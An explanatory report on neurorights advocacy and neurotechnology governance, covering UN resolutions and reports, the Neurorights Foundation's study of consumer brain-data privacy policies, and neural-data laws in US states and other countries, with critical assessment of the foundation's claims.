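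They have found a gap in the definition of torture, but other rules cover much of that gap. Under the Covenant, nobody may be compelled to testify against himself or to confess guilt, whether or not the compulsion causes pain. *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* (2024), a study by the UN Human Rights Council's expert Advisory Committee, calls brain-reading of prisoners "clearly a form of prohibited pressure" and describes using neurotechnology to extract information from detainees by force as already illegal.

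Indian police have used something close to the imagined headset since the 2000s. According to the trade news site Inside BCI (2026), a suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about the crime, while software checks for signs that the person experienced the events. In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that forcing a related brain-wave test on someone violates the constitutional protection against self-incrimination. The judges did not need a neuroright to reach this result, and they still allowed testing with consent, although a suspect may not be able to consent freely.

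It would still matter whether extracting the confession painlessly counted as torture. States that have joined the torture convention must prosecute torturers, even for acts committed abroad, whereas a breach of the fair trial rule may only get the confession thrown out. A general comment on this point would be useful.

However, the paper's solution goes too far. It treats mental privacy as absolute and would class any state interference without consent as cruel, inhuman or degrading. Taken literally, this would mean that a doctor at a public hospital who recorded an unconscious accident victim's EEG before finding a relative was degrading the patient.

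### New rights or old ones

The foundation called for new human rights when it announced the treaty report, but the report mostly recommended new interpretations of existing ones. One reason may be a background paper from the UN human rights office, written two months earlier and quoted in a footnote, which said the first question was whether existing law already provided a sufficient basis. The founders seem to have adopted some of the caution of the officials they were trying to persuade. Today the Neurorights Foundation's *Advocacy* page refers to the need to "clarify and further interpret international law" and does not mention new rights.

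Christoph Bublitz, the legal scholar who had criticised the Neurorights Initiative, was the best-known opponent of new rights. He argued in 2022 that lobbying for them should stop, partly because it encouraged rights inflation, in which each new right devalues the others. The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee cites a later article of his for the alternative of interpreting the core rights broadly and adding practical standards for applying them.

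New rights could also weaken existing ones more directly. If the UN declares mental privacy a new right, a government that has not accepted that right can argue that it never had a duty to respect the privacy of thoughts. Freedom of thought is already absolute, so a state may not restrict it even in an emergency. But governments negotiating a new treaty might insist on exceptions for national security, which would leave people with less protection than they have now.

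Supporters of new rights reply that a right nobody has applied protects little. The Advisory Committee partly agrees, noting that freedom of thought has seen little use and needs specific standards to become "legally relevant". The treaties were also written on the assumption that people have certain abilities, such as the ability to lie, that future devices might take away. And the UN has often written special treaties for problems that general rights already covered. It adopted the torture convention, for example, years after the Covenant had banned torture.

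I think the opponents have the better argument about new rights, and the supporters about new standards.

The confession example supports this. Existing law already forbids the act, but a suspect's lawyer would be better off with an official text to that effect.

The foundation's present position therefore answers most of the objection, but less of it for fair access to mental augmentation. The treaties require access to health care and to assistive technology for disabled people, but it is hard to find a right in them for healthy people to improve their mental abilities. Genser and his co-authors themselves wrote that the Covenant does not meaningfully address the matter. The Advisory Committee says that people with medical needs should come first. Interpreting the treaties to include this neuroright would come close to creating a new right.

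Some critics doubt that brain data need special treatment. The Spanish legal philosopher Pablo de Lora asks whether anyone can trace neural data to an individual the way they can trace DNA (de Lora (2026), in *Neurotecnología, neuroderechos y neurosis de los derechos*). The UN's special rapporteur on privacy believes that such data can identify a person, according to JURIST's *Lack of international model law for neurotechnology and neurodata raises privacy concerns* (2025). Even if de Lora is right about today's headsets, a company that keeps recordings under a customer's account name can identify the customer without using the brain signal.

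### What the UN has done

None of the UN's measures on neurotechnology so far binds a government. The foundation says it contributed to most of them, beginning with *Our Common Agenda*, the plan that Guterres published in September 2021. The plan was the first report by a Secretary-General to mention neurotechnology, but only as one item in a passage about clarifying how human rights apply to new technologies. The foundation says Guterres made neurotechnology a key human rights priority as a result of meeting its team, but no one else attributes the mention to that meeting.

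On 6 October 2022 the Human Rights Council adopted resolution 51/3, which asked its Advisory Committee for a study. In a 2025 report to the council, the privacy rapporteur summarised the resolution as recognising neurotechnology's promise for health along with ethical, legal and social questions. The foundation says it supported the drafting. Chile, whose legislators Yuste had advised, was among the sponsors of the follow-up resolution in 2025, which is some circumstantial evidence of the foundation's influence.

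The Advisory Committee finished its study in August 2024. It found the human rights framework "adequate and flexible" but in need of clarification, and recommended a non-binding set of guiding principles. It also asked states to consider banning or suspending dangerous uses in the military, policing and criminal justice. It was more sober than the founders about the technology, writing that devices could not yet read minds and that most consumer products had no proven effect. The Geneva Academy's *Neurotechnology and Human Rights* similarly cautions that researchers have tried many of the uses under discussion only in clinical studies.

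The study's footnotes are better evidence of the foundation's influence than the foundation's own website. The committee cites the 2017 *Nature* paper for the idea of neurorights, and the foundation's research for investment growth and companies' handling of brain data. It does not cite the 2022 treaty report. It relies repeatedly on Bublitz for the law, and it proposes to build on Ienca and Andorno's four concepts rather than the foundation's five. The committee thus used the foundation mainly as a source on the industry. The committee also had its own expertise, since the study's lead author, Milena Costas Trascasas, had co-written a paper on neurotechnology for the Geneva Academy.

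The Council responded on 2 April 2025 by adopting resolution 58/6, *Neurotechnology and human rights* (UN Human Rights Council, 2025), without a vote. It asked the committee to draft guidelines for applying "the existing human rights framework" to neurotechnology. The committee had hoped to deliver them by the Council's sixtieth session, in autumn 2025, but the Council scheduled them for its sixty-fourth, in early 2027. The United Nations' library record of the draft, also titled *Neurotechnology and human rights*, lists 31 sponsoring states. The United States and China are not among them, although both have large neurotechnology programmes. A year later, Heilprin found in *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind* (2026) that the debate in Geneva was still about applying established rights.

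UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, acted separately. Its member states ordered a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in 2023 and adopted it in November 2025. The recommendation is not a treaty, but members have to submit it to their national authorities and report on what they have done. It advises against non-medical use on children and against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity. An early UNESCO draft combined fair access with respect for people who do not want to take part in every technological development. The foundation's neuroright to augmentation does not mention these people.

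The foundation says its comments gave UNESCO's draft a more careful scope and a firmer scientific basis. It does not say which passages changed, so the claim is hard to check.

The most specific UN document is the Secretary-General's report on neurotechnology in justice systems, A/81/351, dated 27 August 2026. The General Assembly had requested it in December 2024. According to Inside BCI, Guterres recommends a ban on all compulsory or coercive use in the administration of justice, including lie detection and attempts to decode thoughts or memories. He also recommends that courts refuse neural data that officials obtained through torture or in violation of freedom of thought. These rules would cover a confession coerced without pain, because they don't require that the person suffered.

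Guterres also wants limits on the sale and reuse of neural data. When presenting the report in October, a senior UN official warned of risks to privacy and fair trials, and the report warned that recordings from gaming or wellness headsets could be used as evidence in court, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026).

The founders had raised the problem of interrogation in 2021 and 2022, and the foundation later spoke at a UN crime congress on police uses of neurotechnology. They plausibly had some influence on the report, but the foundation does not list it among its UN achievements. The report also drew on other experts. The University of Ottawa's *UN report cites Professor Jennifer Chandler’s research on neuroscientific evidence in law* describes the report's use of her work on how Canadian courts treat such evidence.

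### The seven proposals in late 2026

| Proposal in 2021 | Result |
|---|---|
| Expert commission to define neurorights | No commission. The Council gave the work to its existing Advisory Committee, which has not adopted the five neurorights as its framework. |
| Special advisers on neurorights | No such posts. |
| Regular consultations with leading countries | Partly met. UN bodies have asked states for their views on particular reports and guidelines. |
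| New treaty or protocol | None. The guidelines due in 2027 will not be binding. |
| General comments on neurorights | Recommended by the Advisory Committee in 2024. The Council only invited the treaty committees to give neurotechnology "due consideration". |
| Special rapporteur on neurotechnology | None. The Advisory Committee left the question open because of cost and overlap with existing experts. The privacy rapporteur has taken up the subject. |
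| Specialised UN agency | None. The Advisory Committee suggested considering a general advisory service on digital human rights. |

General comments remain the most realistic of the unmet proposals, since a committee can write one without waiting for governments to negotiate a treaty. The foundation has briefed the UN's torture and racial discrimination committees, but reports no general comment from either. The Advisory Committee's first choice was a new comment on Article 18 of the Covenant, which covers freedom of thought. Yuste, Genser and Herrmann had criticised the current comment, which dates from 1993, in *Horizons*.

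## Consumer devices and domestic privacy law, 2023 to 2026

While the UN was still working on guidelines, three American states passed binding laws on neural data between April 2024 and May 2025, all with the foundation's help and almost no opposition. Genser wanted these laws passed quickly, mainly because of what companies might one day learn from recordings they already have.

### Reading old recordings

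Genser told EFF that wearable devices can gather gigabytes to terabytes of neural data, of which software can now decode "maybe 1%". If companies keep the rest and the software improves, they can decode it later without recording the customer again. Cathy Kipp, the Democrat who sponsored Colorado's law, asked what companies could read in five years from data collected today, according to Truthout's *States Pass Neural Privacy Laws to Protect Brain Data Collected by Devices*.

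*Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) cites genetic testing as a cautionary precedent. By early 2019, more than 26 million people had given DNA to four ancestry and health databases. Detectives caught a murderer by comparing DNA from a crime scene with such data, a use that few people expect when they send in saliva to learn about their ancestors.

Genser's argument is stronger than his figure of 100 million hours of Muse recordings. *Safeguarding Brain Data* puts Muse's users at just over 200,000, so each would have had to record about 500 hours. That is possible for someone who sleeps in the headband, but it seems high as an average. The same study gives a figure of 100 million minutes, or about 1.7 million hours, for Emotiv, so Genser may have confused the two companies.

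The gigabyte figure also looks too high for a simple headband. Four sensors taking 256 readings a second produce about seven megabytes an hour, so recording one gigabyte would take about 140 hours.

Genser's forecast that headsets would soon turn thoughts into text relied on studies such as a December 2023 study from Australia. Yuste described a video from that study in which a volunteer in an EEG cap mentally orders a cappuccino. But Jo and colleagues tested decoders of this general type in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) and found that the decoders could do about as well on random noise as on brain recordings. The usual test gave the software the correct preceding words before each guess, so a language model could often predict the next word without using the brain signal.

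In a more informative test in 2025, researchers at Meta asked volunteers to type sentences they had just memorised, and used software to identify the letters from their brain activity. The software got 67 per cent of the characters wrong with EEG and 32 per cent wrong with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field but requires a scanner in a shielded room. The volunteers' finger movements also gave the software signals that a recording of someone meditating does not contain.

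*Safeguarding Brain Data* is similarly misleading when it cites a study as having decoded speech from MEG and EEG with up to 72.5 per cent accuracy. Participants listened to recorded speech, and the software's answer counted as correct if the right clip was among its ten best guesses out of about 1,600. The 72.5 per cent was for MEG, and the best EEG result was about 19 per cent.

A Stanford team reported in 2025 decoding imagined sentences through implants, so decoding inner speech is possible in principle. But none of these results suggests that anyone could recover sentences from the recordings Muse already holds.

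Health information is a more realistic worry. The study points out that a company could use different software to look for brain disease in good recordings it made to measure attention. It also estimates that a typical device needs only about one ten-thousandth of what it records. Even if that estimate is far off, a company that sells attention scores could keep the scores and delete the recordings.

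### What 30 companies promise

In *Safeguarding Brain Data*, published in April 2024, the foundation examined what companies allow themselves to do with neural data. The researchers searched the internet for devices that record neural data and that anyone can buy without going through a doctor or laboratory. They found 30 companies, most of them selling EEG headsets for sleep, meditation or concentration. Prices ranged from $30 for a BrainLink accessory to $25,000 for a research headset. The researchers excluded devices that only stimulate the brain but included Flow's headset for depression, although stimulation is the only technology they list for it.

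They collected each company's privacy policy, terms of service and similar documents, and wrote to the company up to three times, starting in August 2023, to ask for anything they had missed. Two researchers separately coded every document, answering questions such as whether customers can delete their data, and a third settled disagreements. They then compared the answers with six privacy standards, including the European Union's data protection regulation and California's privacy act.

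| Area of concern | Main counts, out of 30 companies |
|---|---|
| Access to information | 22 had a privacy policy covering the device; 10 promised meaningful notice of changes; 11 answered the researchers; 4 met all the information standards |
| Collection and storage | 4 mentioned collecting as little data as possible; 19 discussed how long they keep data |
| Sharing | 20 said they may share personal data with third parties; 1 said it cannot; 9 were unclear |
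| User rights | 16 let customers withdraw consent; 14 let them delete data; 12 offered both |
| Security | 17 mentioned removing identifying details; 6 mentioned encryption; 5 promised to report breaches; 3 did all of these |

Only 13 of the 30 companies mentioned neural data. Nine others had policies that covered the device but not the brain recordings, and eight had policies only for their websites. Customers of those 17 companies could not tell from the documents what would happen to their recordings. (The study gives this group as 60 per cent of the total, but 17 out of 30 is 57 per cent.) Some companies gave rights only to customers in certain places, such as the European Union.

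These findings are useful. Customers should be able to find out before buying whether a company will keep their recordings.

### Counting silence

The study's most quoted figure, that 29 of the 30 companies "can and may" transfer data to third parties, is less solid. Genser and his co-authors counted 20 companies that had reserved a right to share personal information under certain circumstances, which might mean giving an address to a delivery firm. They then added nine whose policies left it unclear whether they had reserved any such right.

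The study treats sales the same way. Two companies implied that they sell data, four said they do not, and 24 did not mention selling it. The study combines the two and the 24 to conclude that over 85 per cent of companies appear able to sell consumer data under certain circumstances.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can bring a deception case against a company that promises not to sell data and then sells it. A company that has made no promise has more freedom. But European law requires a company to have a legal basis for passing on personal data, so a policy's silence does not give it permission. A company that could sell data may also have no buyer or no wish to sell.

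The founders' later statements dropped these qualifications. The Record's *Neural data privacy an emerging issue as California signs protections into law* paraphrased Yuste as saying that more than half the companies "sold the brain data to unknown third parties". The study found only two companies that implied they sell data of any kind. Yuste or the reporter may have confused selling with sharing, since the study found that over half the companies had explicit provisions for sharing data. Genser told EFF that 29 of the 30 companies had "carte blanche" and could transfer or sell the data, but four had said in writing that they do not sell it.

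The study itself analysed only policy documents and makes no claims about the companies' intentions. It did not trace any recordings to a buyer, so it is evidence that the companies' promises were weak, not that brain data was being sold.

### Colorado, California and Montana

The foundation went to legislators before the study was finished. By April 2024 it was backing bills in Colorado and California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brain-Scanning Privacy Protections Get California Consideration*.

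All three states added neural data to an existing privacy law. Their definitions refer to the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) and the peripheral nervous system (the nerves in the rest of the body).

| Law | What it counts as neural data | What users gain |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system that a device can process | Companies need consent first; users can see, correct and delete data and refuse its sale |
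| California, 2024 | Information from measuring either system, but nothing inferred from non-neural information | Users can see, correct and delete data, stop its sale and limit its use |
| Montana, 2025 | Information captured from either system, but not physical effects such as breathing rate or pupil dilation | Companies need express consent to collect data and separate consent to pass it on; users can see and delete data |

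Colorado's governor signed the first of these laws in April 2024. The Colorado Medical Society and legislators of both parties supported it. Yuste recalls that the Republican who presented the bill in the state Senate called it a "no-brainer", and that only one legislator voted against it. The Record credits Yuste with a key role in both the Colorado and California laws.

The Colorado law has a serious weakness. It treats neural data as a kind of "biological data", which it protects only when a company uses or intends to use the data to identify people. A meditation company that identifies customers by email address and uses their brain signals only to score their calm could argue that the new protection does not apply. If that argument succeeded, much of the market the foundation had surveyed would be exempt.

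California's law has no such condition. Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat, wrote the bill, and the state Senate passed it 38 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1223 (Becker)* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024. The foundation co-sponsored the bill, which in California means that it formally promoted the bill as an outside group. Perseus Strategies calls SB 1223 "the strongest neurorights bill in the world".

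Californians have to ask a company to stop selling their neural data, whereas Montana requires the company to ask first. California's privacy act also applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of more than about $26 million or trade in the data of at least 100,000 people or households. Apple and Meta are well above these thresholds, but many headset makers are probably below them. One company in the foundation's survey had sold to 350 customers in its first year.

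Context's *California adds extra protections for neurological data* quotes another concern that laws about what a privacy policy must contain could add "just another checked box", since customers who don't read the policy now won't read a longer one.

In 2025, Montana's legislature instead added neural data to the state's genetic privacy law, which already had strict consent rules. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, sponsored the bill, and the foundation says it supported the effort. Of the three laws, Montana's best fits the comparison with ancestry databases.

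Other states followed. The law firm Cooley counted at least 15 more bills in May 2025 in its bulletin *Wave of State Legislation Targets Mental Privacy and Neural Data* (2025). By August 2026, Connecticut and Vermont also gave brain data some protection, and Alabama, Illinois, New York and Virginia were considering bills, according to LAist's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026).

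### Brazil, Mexico and Canada

Outside the United States and Chile, the foundation's clearest success is in Rio Grande do Sul, a state in southern Brazil that wrote neurorights into its constitution. Yuste says all 16 parties in the legislature agreed. In Mexico, the foundation says it supported a proposed constitutional amendment and a charter of digital rights that includes neurorights. Charters of this kind usually state principles that courts cannot enforce.

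In Canada, the foundation worked with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a research institute, and persuaded the federal privacy commissioner's office to list neural data as sensitive in its guidance on existing law. The change was made in February 2026, according to LAist. The guidance does not bind courts, but Canadian companies generally need a person's express consent to handle sensitive information, so it could change what they do without a vote in parliament.

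For its own part in all three countries, the foundation is the main source.

### Congress and the workplace

The foundation has had less success in Washington. In 2024 it got neural data added to the American Privacy Rights Act, a bipartisan bill that would have protected about a dozen categories of personal data. Yuste credits Senator Maria Cantwell with including the provision at his urging. The bill died before any committee voted on it. Genser blamed the number of categories, since each had an industry association to defend it.

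In September 2025 Cantwell and fellow Democratic senators Chuck Schumer and Ed Markey introduced the MIND Act. It would have the Federal Trade Commission study neural data and recommend rules, but would not itself restrict companies. Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the United States still had no comprehensive federal privacy law in November 2026. The commission can already act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data. Genser hopes that companies facing different rules in every state will eventually ask Congress for a common minimum standard.

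California legislators meanwhile turned to employers' use of neural data. Emotiv says Dell used Emotiv devices to experiment with personalised break schedules, and Hitachi's SmartCap headbands monitor the alertness of truckers and miners. A 2025 bill on automated decisions at work originally covered neural data, but legislators removed that provision to win votes, and Newsom vetoed the bill anyway.

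Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, a Democrat, tried again with Assembly Bill 1883. Hospitals, grocers, local governments and other employers opposed it as too broad, and legislators narrowed it considerably. Earlier drafts, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), would have barred employers from inferring a worker's religion or disability and allowed workers to sue, but legislators removed both provisions. Newsom signed the narrowed bill on 30 September 2026.

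The law, as printed in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect neural data or infer a worker's emotional state. The penalty is up to $500 for each violation. Employers can still use surveillance tools "to ensure safety", an exception that probably covers headbands that monitor fatigue, the best-established use of neurotechnology at work. Some aerospace and defence work is also exempt.

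Damianos argued for regulation in LAist while the bill was pending, warning that people could lose jobs or insurance because of their brain data. There is no sign that the foundation led this campaign, although it had led the one in 2024. Labour unions had their own reasons to want limits on surveillance.

### The same inference from a watch

California's definition of neural data covers recordings from an EEG headband but not heart rate data from a watch, even if two companies use these devices to estimate stress and sell the same score to the same insurer. The watch data may still count as health information, which would give the customer some protection outside the neural data law.

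Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, thinks this is a basic flaw. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026), he argues that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient, because companies can learn so much about people's mental activity from other data. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University who advises legislators on mental privacy, told LAist that neural data currently reveal less about workers than their keystrokes, social media activity or heart rate. *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from*, an October 2026 article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, proposes an alternative.

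Solove also criticises definitions that leave out the peripheral nervous system, as Connecticut's does. This omission affects devices such as Meta's Neural Band, which reads electrical signals at the wrist, where nerves drive the muscles. California's law arguably covers those signals, but Connecticut's does not. In Montana, a company could argue that they are only a physical effect of neural activity.

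Sean Pauzauskie, the foundation's medical director, accepts the narrow scope. He told KFF Health News that the spirit of the three state laws is to protect the neural data themselves, not to regulate any algorithm that uses them. One defense the foundation can offer is that the laws addressed a real gap. A hospital has to protect a patient's EEG under health privacy law, but a company could make the same recording with a consumer headset and face almost no rules. Standard legal definitions of biometric data, which bring to mind fingerprints and iris scans, did not clearly cover neural data either.

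The second defence is political. Congress failed to pass a bill protecting a dozen kinds of data, while states passed protections for neural data almost unanimously. Solove's more ambitious reform would face the same opposition that defeated the federal bill. This is a good reason to begin with neural data, but it does not answer Farahany's point that other data reveal more today.

AB 1883 suggests that legislators can regulate data by both its source and its use. It bans the collection of neural data, which is a rule based on source, and it also bans the use of software to infer emotions, whether the software analyses a face, a voice or a brain signal.

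Rules about use also have a weakness, as Genser's argument about old recordings shows. Legislators cannot list uses that nobody has thought of yet, and a customer may never learn that a company has analysed her recordings again. Limits on collecting and keeping the data do not depend on detecting such reuse. State Senator Tom Umberg of California proposed combining the two approaches, according to Government Technology's *Calif. Bill Would Regulate Brain-Computer Interface Data*. Under his proposal, companies could use data from brain-computer interfaces only for the purpose they collected it for, and would then have to delete it.
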